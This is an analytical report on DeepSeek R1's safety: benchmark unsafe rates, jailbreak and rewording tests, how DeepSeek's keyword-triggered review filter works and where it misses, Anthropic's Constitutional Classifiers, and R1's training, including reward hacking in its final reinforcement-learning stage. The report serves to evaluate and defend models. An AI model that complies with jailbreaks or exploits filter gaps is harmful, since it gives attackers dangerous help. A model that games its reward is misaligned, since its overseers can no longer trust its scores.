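New prompts produced a similar overall rate. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) used 120 requests, 20 in each of the same six categories. Language models drafted the requests, and people checked and edited them. Under StrongREJECT's scoring, R1-0528 scored 30.0% overall, with 75% on cybercrime, 5% on illegal activities and zero on harassment. The similar rate makes it less likely that the 30% on HarmBench was due to that benchmark's particular wording, although R1-0528 is a revised model and 20 requests per category is very few.

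DeepSeek's own HarmBench result for R1 was much worse. Without the company's filter, R1 had a safety score of 35.0%, so 65.0% of its answers were unsafe. GPT-4o scored 72.7% and o1 scored 84.0%, both with any filters OpenAI applied.

Requests for song lyrics and other copyrighted text, which DeepSeek blamed for the result, can explain only part of the difference. If DeepSeek used all 400 of HarmBench's text requests, a 65% failure rate means 260 failures. Even if R1 failed on all 100 copyright requests, it must also have failed on at least 160 of the other 300, or 53%. That is well above the 30% in *Thoughtology*, though the 300 include 100 requests with supporting passages, which may be harder to refuse.

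The 35% also calls for caution because DeepSeek used GPT-4o as the judge instead of HarmBench's own. This may well have improved the grading, but it means the score can't be compared directly with HarmBench scores from other studies. If GPT-4o also replaced the separate matching test for copyrighted text, an answer with invented lyrics could have counted as a failure. The score also counts harmful material in R1's reasoning trace, which lowers it further. The comparison with GPT-4o and o1 is more reliable in terms of judging, since the same judge graded all three, but R1 was tested without a filter while the other two were tested as complete services.

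HarmBench was also the exception among the six public benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 plain requests about topics such as suicide, scams and child abuse, R1 gave safe answers 97.5% of the time and GPT-4o 98.5%. On Do-Not-Answer, a broader set of risky questions, R1 scored 94.8% and GPT-4o 90.6%. DeepSeek didn't report scores without its filter for these two tests, so the results are weaker evidence about a self-hosted copy.

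### Fifty languages, and Chinese in particular

DeepSeek also tested translation, another simple rewording, by putting its in-house questions into 50 languages. It translated only a sample of the questions into the less common languages, for a total of 9,330 questions across all languages. Without its filter, R1 scored 74.2%, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

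A safe answer that engaged with the question earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so these scores are not refusal rates. If u is the unsafe share and r the refused share, the score is 1 − u − 0.2r. On the original Chinese and English questions, R1 answered 25.2% unsafely and refused 5.6%, which gives a score of 73.7%. GPT-4o answered 22.0% unsafely and refused 17.1%, which gives 74.6%. Each model's score across 50 languages is within a point of its score on the original questions, so translation made almost no difference on average. R1 scored at least 60% in every language, while GPT-4o scored below 60% in two.

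*AIR-BENCH Live* reports consistent results. R1 averaged 0.45 on the new English prompts and 0.48 when their Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese translations were included.

In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test cases based on a Chinese government standard for AI services, each in Chinese and English. Two judge models graded the answers, and people checked a sample. The full R1 gave unsafe answers to between 14.8% and 28.0% of the Chinese prompts, depending on the category, and to between 54.3% and 69.0% of the English ones.

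Ying and colleagues found that unsafe rates were 21.7 points higher in English than in Chinese, averaged across R1 and V3, but R1 accounted for almost all of the gap. Across the four categories they scored, R1's mean unsafe rate was about 62% in English and 22% in Chinese, while V3's was about 13% and 9%.

The researchers attributed the difference to R1's visible reasoning. *Thoughtology* reports that R1 often wrote no reasoning trace when asked about cultural values in Chinese, which may help explain why it would do worse in English. If the judges in Ying's study read the trace, they had less text to object to in Chinese. The subjects may also matter, since one category is violation of "core socialist values" and DeepSeek had reason to train R1 on such questions especially in Chinese. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

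On the Chinese prompts, Alibaba's API-served Qwen-Max averaged 3.6% unsafe answers, far below R1. Alibaba's open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 26.6%, slightly above it.

*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), by Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom, found R1 safer than V3, apparently the opposite of Ying and colleagues' result. R1 refused 67.6% of risky Chinese questions and gave harmful answers to none, while V3 refused 59.8% and gave harmful answers to 0.4%.

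R1 can answer a risky question without causing harm, so the results conflict less than they seem to. For instance, it refused only 32.0% of the questions about discrimination, yet its harm rate on them was zero. That zero is somewhat doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues' examples of bad answers include one in which R1 suggested ways to discriminate by age through a company's culture. If an answer like that did not count as harmful, the harm rate must have left out answers that another judge would flag.

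### Changes of tense, style and purpose

ASTRAL took its writing styles and kinds of persuasion from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a set of 440 harmful requests with 20 rewordings of each. The rewordings also include translations and encoded text. Unlike ASTRAL, SORRY-Bench includes the original requests, so researchers can measure the effect of each rewording.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested those rewordings on 17 model set-ups, including the smallest distilled R1, which has 1.5 billion parameters. This model complied with 83.6% of the original requests and 91.0% under its worst rewording, an appeal to authority. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model not built for reasoning, went from 13.1% to 91.5% under its own worst rewording. The small R1's rate rose less because it was already complying with most requests. The researchers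 picked the worst of 20 rewording styles after seeing the results, so neither maximum describes everyday use.

The 83.6% is also weak evidence about the full R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters as the model tested. Even for small models, the figure depends heavily on the judge. SORRY-Bench's own judge, which produced the 83.6%, checks whether the model fulfilled the request. When Latif and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to label final answers as safe or unsafe, the two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models they audited had unsafe rates between 54% and 58% on SORRY-Bench.

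The effect of tense alone is harder to assess, because none of the R1 tests above tried each request once in the present tense and once in the past. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) introduced the past-tense test six months before R1 came out. It turns each of 100 harmful requests into a question about how people did such things in the past. The researchers generated several versions of each request and counted a success if any version drew an unsafe answer. That small search makes the test a jailbreak rather than a simple rewording.

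The evidence on stated purpose is only slightly better. Some of ASTRAL's role-play prompts state a purpose, for example by presenting the user as an analyst studying misinformation, and role-play was among the styles that produced the most failures. But those prompts change the role, the purpose and the request at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the purpose.

### Why the rates range from 12% to over 90%

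The table converts safety rates into unsafe rates where it can. "R1" means the full model.

| Study | Model version | Level of test | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrieta and colleagues (ASTRAL) | R1 70B (distilled) | Simple rewordings | GPT-3.5, then people | 12.0% unsafe; o3-mini beta 1.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues, AIR-Bench | R1 | Plain requests and dialect | GPT-4o | 48.4% unsafe; o3-mini 29.9% |
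| Zhou and colleagues, cyberattacks | R1 | Plain requests | GPT-4o | 92.6% unsafe; o3-mini 19.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues, phishing | R1 | Plain instruction, several turns | GPT-4o | 100% unsafe; o3-mini 5% |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | R1 | Plain requests | Llama Guard | 30.0% unsafe |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528 | Plain requests | StrongREJECT scoring | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek, HarmBench | R1, no filter | Plain requests | GPT-4o | 65.0% unsafe; GPT-4o 27.3% |
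| DeepSeek, 50 languages | R1, no filter | Translations | GPT-4o | Safety score 74.2%; GPT-4o 75.2% |
| Ying and colleagues | R1 | Plain requests in two languages | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B | About 22% unsafe in Chinese, 62% in English |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1 | Risky questions in Chinese | Benchmark's harm and refusal labels | 0% harmful; 67.6% refused |
| *AIR-BENCH Live* | R1 | Plain requests, appeals to authority, translations | GPT-5.4-mini | Safety score 0.48; GPT-4o 0.57 |
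| Latif and colleagues | R1 1.5B (distilled) | Plain, then worst of 20 rewordings | SORRY-Bench's judge | 83.6%, then 91.0% complied |

The subject of the requests explains more of the range in compliance rates than any other factor. *Thoughtology* used the same model, judge and benchmark throughout, yet R1's rate ran from 5.3% on harassment to 58.8% on misinformation. A test with only cyberattack requests will produce a very high rate, while ASTRAL, whose 14 subjects include child abuse and self-harm, will produce a lower one.

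The rates also depend on how each study defined an unsafe answer. Zhou and colleagues counted any cyberattack answer that contained something useful as unsafe, while Arrieta and colleagues counted only answers that people had confirmed as unsafe. Including distilled models widens the range further, since both the 12.0% and the 91.0% come from them, and one of those models is tiny. The level of the test makes less difference within this table than between plain requests and jailbreaks. Translation changed R1's score by less than a point in DeepSeek's test, though Ying's English result is a large exception.

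R1 complied with nearly all standard harmful prompts in some tests but not others, so it is misleading to say that it did so generally. It complied with nearly all of them in Zhou's cyberattack and phishing tests, and Cisco's program eventually got an answer to every HarmBench request it tried. But on HarmBench's plain requests outside copyright, about 70% of R1's answers were not harmful. Many of those answers may not have been refusals. In DeepSeek's in-house test, R1 declined only 5.6% of the plain questions and gave answers that the judge considered responsible to about 69%.

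How far R1 trailed API-served models varied by model. It trailed o3-mini on every harmful-request test that Zhou and colleagues ran, by more than 70 points on two of them. It was about level with GPT-4o on the 2024 AIR-Bench prompts, in testing across 50 languages, and on DeepSeek's in-house questions, but well behind it on HarmBench.

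## How much of the gap comes from filters that a self-hosted copy lacks?

DeepSeek runs a filter around R1 in its own services, but the downloaded weights do not include it. DeepSeek's staff tested R1 with and without the filter. With it, R1 gave about as many unsafe answers to plain questions as OpenAI's o1, and fewer under jailbreaks. Without it, R1 gave nearly three times as many as o1 on plain questions and seven times as many under jailbreaks. The missing filter could therefore explain the whole gap, but o1 was tested as a complete service, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its score comes from a filter.

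### How DeepSeek's filter works

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper calls the filter a "risk control system". After each round of conversation, the system checks the user's message against a fixed list of keywords that often come up in dangerous or ethically sensitive requests. If it finds one, it sends the message and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3 with a review prompt. V3 writes a short analysis and lists the numbers of any safety standards that the answer breaks. The system then decides whether to retract the answer.

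The review prompt contains eleven standards. One forbids advice on illegal activities, including making weapons or drugs, hacking and fraud. Another requires V3 to watch for jailbreaks and to count an unsafe answer as a violation even if it carries a disclaimer. Several have little to do with the harms in HarmBench, such as those that forbid predicting earthquakes or lottery numbers, explaining how to get around network restrictions, and anything that conflicts with local laws and policies.

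Suppose someone asks R1 for a phishing email and the word "phishing" is on the list. R1 writes the email, V3 flags it as breaking the standard on illegal activities, and the system withdraws it. If no word in the request is on the list, V3 never reviews the exchange, however harmful the answer is.

Because the review comes after the answer, a user may see some of the text before it disappears. Fortune (2025) described this in R1's app and web versions in January 2025. When asked about Tiananmen Square, R1 began displaying information about the massacre, then replaced it with a stock apology. DeepSeek's tests count a retracted answer as a rejection, so they may overstate the protection for users who read the answer as it appears.

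### Does it cover the app, the API or both?

DeepSeek's paper doesn't distinguish between the web chat and the API. Outside tests show that both had some kind of filter in early 2025, but they don't show that both used the system described in the paper.

For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested the web chat in March 2025. They asked 80 politically sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and read the traffic between the browser and the server. This let them distinguish blocks by a filter from refusals by the model. The service blocked 88 of the 240 question versions at least once. About 62% of the blocks came after an answer had begun, and by then the user's computer had received, on average, most of a normal-length answer.

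Other blocks came before the model had written anything. The system in DeepSeek's paper reviews completed exchanges, so the web chat must have had at least one further filter. Ablove and colleagues' results show that this filter existed, but they provide little evidence of how well it stops harmful requests, because the study tested V3 rather than R1 and asked about politics, not crime.

The best evidence on the API comes from *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara sent 646 prompts to R1 in February and March 2025, nearly all on topics that Chinese authorities had censored in the press. The API rejected four with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and returned an empty answer to eight more. Together these were 1.9% of the prompts, compared with 37% of the questions in the web chat test by Ablove and colleagues, who chose their questions to provoke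 blocking. The API's filter was probably lighter, but because the questions were chosen differently, comparing the two rates doesn't establish how much lighter.

DeepSeek's API still has a content filter, which its *Chat Completions API* documentation listed in late 2026 among the reasons an answer can stop. A test of R1 through that API therefore measures the weights and the filter together.

*R1dacted* (2025) reports that a locally run R1, which lacks the filter, still refuses some political questions about China or gives a stock positive answer, in both cases without writing any reasoning. DeepSeek evidently trained some refusals into the model itself.

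The filter may also have improved during 2025, so DeepSeek may have measured a different version from the one KELA got past. KELA's jailbreaks worked in January, through what appears to be DeepSeek's own chat service. DeepSeek's safety report includes comparison scores that its staff collected in April.

### R1 with and without the filter

DeepSeek made the comparison on its in-house questions, first as written and then with its jailbreak templates applied. Each share of safe answers below is 100% minus the other two shares.

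| Result | R1 without filter | R1 with filter | o1 as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions: unsafe | 25.2% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| Plain questions: rejected | 5.6% | 27.3% | 50.4% |
| Plain questions: safe answer | 69.2% | 64.2% | 40.6% |
| Jailbreaks: unsafe | 85.9% | 4.3% | 12.1% |
| Jailbreaks: rejected | 1.9% | 87.3% | 79.8% |
| Jailbreaks: safe answer | 12.2% | 8.4% | 8.1% |

On plain questions, filtered R1 and o1 differed by about six answers in 1,120, which could easily be due to chance. Under jailbreaks, filtered R1 did better than every other company's model in the test, including o1.

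If the filter only turned answers into rejections, the table's figures imply that it caught about two-thirds of the unsafe answers to plain questions (16.7 of 25.2 points) and 95% of those under jailbreaks (81.6 of 85.9 points). It probably did better against jailbreaks because their templates are long and full of suspicious language, so they trigger the keyword list more often, and because V3's review prompt includes a specific warning about them.

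By the same arithmetic, the filter also removed answers that the judge would have called safe. On plain questions these came to 5.0 points, about one safe answer for every three unsafe ones removed. Under jailbreaks they came to 3.8 of 12.2 points, nearly a third of R1's few safe answers. All of these questions were risky, so these results don't measure how often the filter retracts answers to harmless ones.

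The benefit also varied by subject. For questions about illegal activities, the filter cut unsafe answers from 28.9% to 6.6% and raised rejections from 8.6% to 39.1%. For discrimination, unsafe answers fell only from 19.7% to 9.1%. Requests about crime probably contain more filter keywords than prejudiced questions do. Without the filter, R1 had the highest unsafe rate on illegal activities of any model in the table, so DeepSeek's statement that R1 "performs exceptionally well" in that category is true only with the filter.

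On HarmBench, the filter raised the safety score from 35.0% to 89.3%, above o1's 84.0%. Across 50 languages, it raised the score from 74.2% to 85.9%, close to the 88.3% of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These gains may be slightly overstated because DeepSeek wrote the in-house questions, the filter's standards and the judge's instructions. If the filter and the judge use similar definitions of unsafe content, the filter will appear more accurate than it would to an independent grader. That could plausibly shift the results by a few points, but it is very unlikely to shift them by 80.

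### What the other models' scores leave open

DeepSeek concluded that open models are easier to jailbreak than closed ones "because of the lack of a risk control system in locally deployed models". Its results show that adding a filter is enough to close R1's gap with o1, but they don't show that the lack of a filter caused the gap, since a filter could also compensate for a weakness in the model itself.

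Each score for an API-served model reflects both the model's training and any filters around it, so their effects are hard to separate. Suppose a model on its own gives unsafe answers at rate u, and a filter catches a share c of them. The service then has an unsafe rate of u × (1 − c). For R1 under jailbreaks, DeepSeek measured an unsafe rate of 85.9% without its filter and 4.3% with it, so c is about 95%. For o1, only the service's rate of 12.1% is known. If OpenAI used no filter, that is also the model's own rate. If a filter caught 86% of unsafe answers, o1 on its own would be as easy to jailbreak as R1. DeepSeek's fairly simple filter caught more than 86%, so this is plausible.

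Tests of a filtered service can miss large differences between the underlying models. Without the filter, DeepSeek's V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreaks and R1 to 85.9%. With the filter, the rates were 2.3% and 4.3%, which would make the two models seem about equally robust.

DeepSeek's claims about o1 go beyond its evidence here. When discussing plain questions, DeepSeek says o1 is "presumably" behind strict outside controls, but when discussing jailbreaks, it presents o1's reliance on them as a finding. A high rejection rate could come from a strong filter or from a model trained to decline often. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the boundary between the two in closed systems as "empirically opaque".

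The rejection rates do, however, limit how many unsafe answers a filter could have blocked, because each blocked answer counts as a rejection. Even if every rejection was a blocked unsafe answer, the model's own unsafe rate could be no higher than the service's unsafe rate plus its rejection rate. The table applies this limit to DeepSeek's figures.

| Model | Plain: unsafe | Plain: highest possible without a filter | Jailbreak: unsafe | Jailbreak: highest possible without a filter |
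|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.2% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 39.1% | 30.4% | 87.7% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 59.4% | 12.1% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open-weight) | 13.8% | 19.2% | 29.7% | 54.9% |
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 25.2% (measured) | 85.9% | 85.9% (measured) |

For o1 and GPT-4o, the limits are too high to be useful, because filters could account for all of their advantage over R1 or none of it. Claude's unsafe rate under jailbreaks was 59.7 points lower than R1's, and blocking can account for at most 21.9 of those points. On plain questions the gap was 14.5 points, and blocking can account for at most 3.6. Most of Claude's advantage in this test must therefore have come from something other than a filter that blocks answers.

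This calculation would fail if the service protected Claude without producing rejections, for example by adding a hidden safety instruction to suspicious prompts. The model would then give a careful answer, and the judge would label it safe. A self-hosted model would still lack this instruction, so the instruction would count towards the filter explanation in a broad sense.

The results for Qwen2.5-72B also count against DeepSeek's conclusion. Alibaba publishes the model's weights, yet its unsafe rate under jailbreaks was about the same as GPT-4o's (29.7% against 30.4%). Even on the most pessimistic assumption, its unsafe rate without any filter would be 31 points below R1's 85.9%. Lacking a filter leaves a model exposed, but does not by itself account for a rate as high as R1's.

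### The missing measurement

Separating the two explanations would require testing o1 or Claude on the same questions with the external filters switched off, then comparing the results with R1's. Testing every model behind one common filter would be less informative, because V3 and R1 looked similar behind DeepSeek's filter.

Outsiders usually can't switch off a developer's filters, but governments sometimes can. For its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI had access to versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards disabled. It used them only for capability tests, where refusals would have lowered the scores. If CAISI had run its safeguard tests on both these and the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it could have compared each of those two models with and without its filters.

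Testers without special access can at least record whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model. Google's API, for instance, returns a code when it blocks a prompt, and Google's *Safety and content filters* documentation describes the filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour. OpenAI's API also reported its rejections, so Arrieta and colleagues could count them. Such counts show how many prompts the filter blocked, but not how the model would have answered them.

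### Constitutional Classifiers: one model, two conditions

In the nearest published substitute, Anthropic tested one of its own models with and without a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. The second can therefore stop a harmful answer partway instead of retracting it afterwards. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that language models had generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the list and generate new training data.

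Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers as filters, using 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about dangerous weapons. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

These rates are almost identical to R1's 85.9% and 4.3%, but only by coincidence. Anthropic's prompts covered a narrow range of subjects and included attacks already known to work, while DeepSeek combined ordinary templates with questions on 28 subjects, from gambling to family ethics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own unsafe rate on DeepSeek's jailbreaks was at most about 48%, unless hidden instructions helped it refuse. So Anthropic's experiment does not show that Claude without a filter is as vulnerable to jailbreaks as R1.

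It does show that a developer with a strong interest in safety training still had a model that failed against most of a tough set of jailbreaks, and that a filter outside the model stopped nearly all of them. On such attacks, comparing a filtered API-served model with an unfiltered open-weight one could produce an 80-point gap even if the two models were equally well trained.

The later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), mainly reduced the compute required. Its classifiers judge an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own when the request was disguised. A lightweight check runs on every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go to a check that needs more compute. The first check can be a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity instead of its text. The system used one-fortieth of the compute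 of a baseline that ran the full conversation check every time, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

DeepSeek's filter follows the same basic plan, with a keyword list as the first check and V3 as the second, which takes more compute. A keyword list is a much cruder first check than a trained classifier. DeepSeek's 27.3% rejection rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05% because DeepSeek tested only risky questions, while Anthropic measured ordinary traffic.

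### Kimi K3 through two hosts

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, August 2026) compared two hosted versions of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in July. Moonshot hosted one with its filter active, and the American company Together hosted the other using the official weights and no filter.

When K3 was accessed through Moonshot, 98% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and 70% of the 250 harmless ones went unanswered. Through Together, K3 refused 86.5% of the unsafe prompts and 4.0% of the harmless ones. The rate through Moonshot was therefore 11.5 percentage points higher for unsafe prompts and 66 points higher for harmless ones.

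The comparison has a serious flaw, which Agarwal acknowledges. Reasoning was on in the Moonshot tests and off in the Together tests, so either the filter or the reasoning could have caused the difference. Some other results differed even more between the two services. When Agarwal asked K3 to argue for plainly harmful things, it never did so through Moonshot but did 58% of the time through Together. The audit cannot separate the two possible causes of this difference because it did not include tests through Together with reasoning on.

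Moonshot returned an empty answer to most of the harmless prompts, whereas a model that refuses normally writes a refusal. Agarwal therefore attributes the 70% to Moonshot's filter. The filter probably explains most of the difference, although a reasoning model can also return an empty answer if it reaches its token limit while thinking. The XSTest figures in the audit's appendix also don't match those in the main text, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the size of the gap.

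The audit also found that a filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 multiple-choice questions Agarwal gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, an API-served model. The questions test knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Sonnet scored 26.4% overall, with blocked questions counted as wrong, but 65.1% on the questions that got through. A tester who missed the blocks would have concluded that Sonnet knew very little biology.

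K3's results suggest that filtered access is not always better. A self-hosted K3 already refused most unsafe prompts, and Moonshot's filter appears to have added modest protection while blocking most harmless questions with alarming wording. DeepSeek's filter added much more protection to R1, which refused far less on its own.

### What a self-hoster can add

DeepSeek recommends that anyone who builds a service on R1 add a similar filter, and its paper prints the full review prompt. A developer can adapt the standards, for instance by dropping the ban on predicting lottery numbers, but has to compile a keyword list. Reviewing with V3 is also expensive for a small operator because V3 is as large as R1 and needs comparable hardware. Using the keyword list to select which conversations to review reduces this cost.

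A guard model is a cheaper option. It is a language model, usually a small one, that a developer has trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, which *Thoughtology* used as a judge, is an open-weight example. An operator can run it on the user's message, on R1's answer or on both. Checking the answer is especially useful with R1, because a harmless-looking prompt can lead to a harmful answer. The operator also has to decide whether to check the reasoning trace or hide it from users.

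Cloud hosts also offer filters. Microsoft's 2024 *Content filtering* documentation describes classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with four severity levels, and optional detectors for jailbreaks and for known text and code. None of the four main categories is cybercrime, where R1 did worst in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so a service that relied on those categories alone could still write phishing emails. Google's filters let customers adjust some thresholds but not the block on prohibited content, which is usually child sexual abuse material.

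A filter's detection rate can depend heavily on the type of request. DeepSeek's filter caught about 66% of unsafe answers to plain questions and 95% of those to jailbreak prompts, with the same model and the same standards. Operators therefore have to test a filter on requests like those their own users send, including harmless ones.

Even a low false-alarm rate can block many harmless requests, because most users ask for nothing harmful. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. In 100,000 requests, it will stop 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, close to what Anthropic achieved in 2026, it would wrongly block about 50. Operators of a general chat service can tolerate a 0.05% rate much more easily than a 1% rate, and may switch off a guard with the higher rate.

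Anyone running a self-hosted model can switch off its filter with one change to the software, which is the main limit on any such filter. A company that offers R1 to the public can use a filter to protect itself from its users, but someone who downloads R1 to misuse it won't install one.

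## How much of the gap comes from training?

DeepSeek built two chat models, V3 and R1, from the same base model and tested both without its filter. When it combined risky questions with jailbreak templates, V3 gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time and R1 85.9%. GPT-4o, tested as a complete service, did so 30.4% of the time. If R1 had matched V3's rate, its gap with GPT-4o would have shrunk by about nine-tenths, from 55.5 points to 6, without any filter.

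The difference between V3 and R1 comes from what DeepSeek did after building the base model. Training for reasoning may have weakened R1's refusals, or DeepSeek may have given R1 too little safety training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls R1's harmful answers unsurprising because R1 had no extensive safety training, but it also asks how reasoning training affects safety, since R1 did worse than V3.

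### R1's training, stage by stage

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained to predict text from web pages and e-books but not to act as an assistant. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to turn it into an experimental model, R1-Zero. This training rewarded only correct answers to checkable problems and reasoning laid out in the required format. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes four further stages that produced R1.

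DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base to reproduce thousands of "cold-start" examples. These were R1-Zero's solutions, which annotators and language models had rewritten as a first-person train of thought. DeepSeek's main aim was to improve users' experience, and the paper mentions no safety examples.

The second stage consisted of more reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an extra reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. The paper describes no safety reward for this stage either.

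For the third stage, DeepSeek had the resulting model write solutions to many more problems, kept the correct ones and added ordinary chat material. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the combined 804,745 samples. Mathematics, code, science and logic made up 78% of the samples. The other 22%, labelled "general", included creative writing, question answering and role-play. DeepSeek lists no safety category, but the general samples may include some refusals, because DeepSeek took part of this group from V3's training data.

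DeepSeek used safety rewards in the fourth stage of training, a final round of reinforcement learning. It trained a safety reward model, a language model that scores answers for safety, on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. This model scored R1's whole response, including the reasoning trace, on 12,000 questions meant to test harmlessness. Another reward model scored only the final answer for helpfulness, on 66,000 questions. DeepSeek used these two reward models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

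Those last 400 steps probably covered few safety questions. The second stage used 32 questions per step, and DeepSeek says it kept most of that stage's settings. At that rate, the 400 steps had room for 12,800 questions of every kind. Harmlessness questions made up about 7% of the roughly 166,000 questions DeepSeek had collected for reinforcement learning, so a proportional draw would have included only about 900 of them. If DeepSeek used only general questions in those steps, the draw would have included about 2,000, still far fewer than the 627,000 reasoning samples in stage three.

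The training method also limits what R1 can learn from each question. R1 wrote 16 answers per question, and the program compared each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If R1 complies with a harmful request all 16 times and every answer gets the same score, R1 learns nothing from that request. R1 would therefore learn to resist jailbreaks only from questions where it already resisted some of the time. The paper doesn't report whether any of the 12,000 questions used jailbreaks.

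DeepSeek kept this phase short because of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without giving better answers. DeepSeek documented this with the helpfulness reward, where scores kept rising while R1's results in programming contests fell. It reported no such problem with the safety reward, so a longer phase with safety rewards alone might have been possible.

Even so, this short final stage changed R1 a great deal. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, R1's score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. The stage used more than five times as many helpfulness questions as harmlessness questions, so it may have made R1 more likely to comply with requests even as it trained the model to avoid harmful answers. DeepSeek published results on about 20 benchmarks for R1-Zero, three intermediate versions and the final R1,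 but none of those benchmarks measures safety.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI had used a different method for o1. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its reasoning models the text of its safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering. The method had four steps:

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
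2. It gave that model harmful and borderline prompts along with the relevant rules, and collected the reasoning and answers. A reward model that could see the rules filtered out poor examples.
3. It removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so that the model learned to recall the rules for itself.
4. It applied reinforcement learning, again with a reward model that could see the rules.

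In OpenAI's main example, a user encodes a request for help avoiding the police. o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, refers to the rule against helping people break the law, identifies the trick, and then refuses.

R1's safety reward gave it only scores, so it had to infer the rules from them. OpenAI identified this weakness in earlier safety training, in which models had to "reverse engineer" the desired behaviour from labelled examples. OpenAI and DeepSeek both trained for reasoning first and added safety rewards later, so the order of training can't explain why o1 did better. OpenAI did not publish how much safety data it used, which rules out a direct comparison with DeepSeek's 12,000 questions.

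OpenAI reported that o1 did much better than GPT-4o on safety tests, resisting more StrongREJECT jailbreaks while wrongly refusing fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment training, because o1 and GPT-4o also differed in many other ways.

The method also left o1's successor, o3, sensitive to wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two requests for the same hazardous technical information. It refused the one that sounded more malicious and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise. They attributed this to OpenAI having trained o3 to judge the user's intent, which a change of wording can hide.

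For GPT-5, OpenAI kept deliberative alignment but changed the reward to the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly dangerous answer scores zero however helpful it is, and a safe but useless refusal scores low. The model can score well by giving general information without the dangerous details, or by declining and suggesting an alternative.

Yuan and colleagues tested the new reward by training two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in the type of safety training. The architecture, the amount of safety training and the other data were the same. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the version trained with the new reward was safer than the other when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe when the intent was plainly malicious. The type of safety training can therefore affect a reasoning model's behaviour even when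 the amount stays the same. Nobody has published a controlled experiment of this kind for R1.

OpenAI still trains its current models to reason about company policies, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and has added training against jailbreaks written by other language models. It runs the system card's jailbreak tests without its product filters, so the results reflect the model's own training, which DeepSeek's tests of o1 could not show. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited new training techniques. Some of that improvement may come from the choice of prompts, since the system card warns that its fixed set of jailbreaks was designed to defeat earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that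 OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra was not simply recognising familiar attacks.

### V3 and R1 without filters

The closest thing to a controlled comparison for R1 is with V3, which is the same size. DeepSeek asked both models the same questions and used the same judge for their answers. All results below are without the filter.

| DeepSeek's test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions: unsafe | 17.6% | 25.2% |
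| – discrimination | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| – illegal activities | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| – harm to people | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| – ethics | 13.1% | 16.9% |
| Jailbreaks: unsafe | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| Jailbreaks: rejected | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| Jailbreaks: safe answer | 54.7% | 12.2% |
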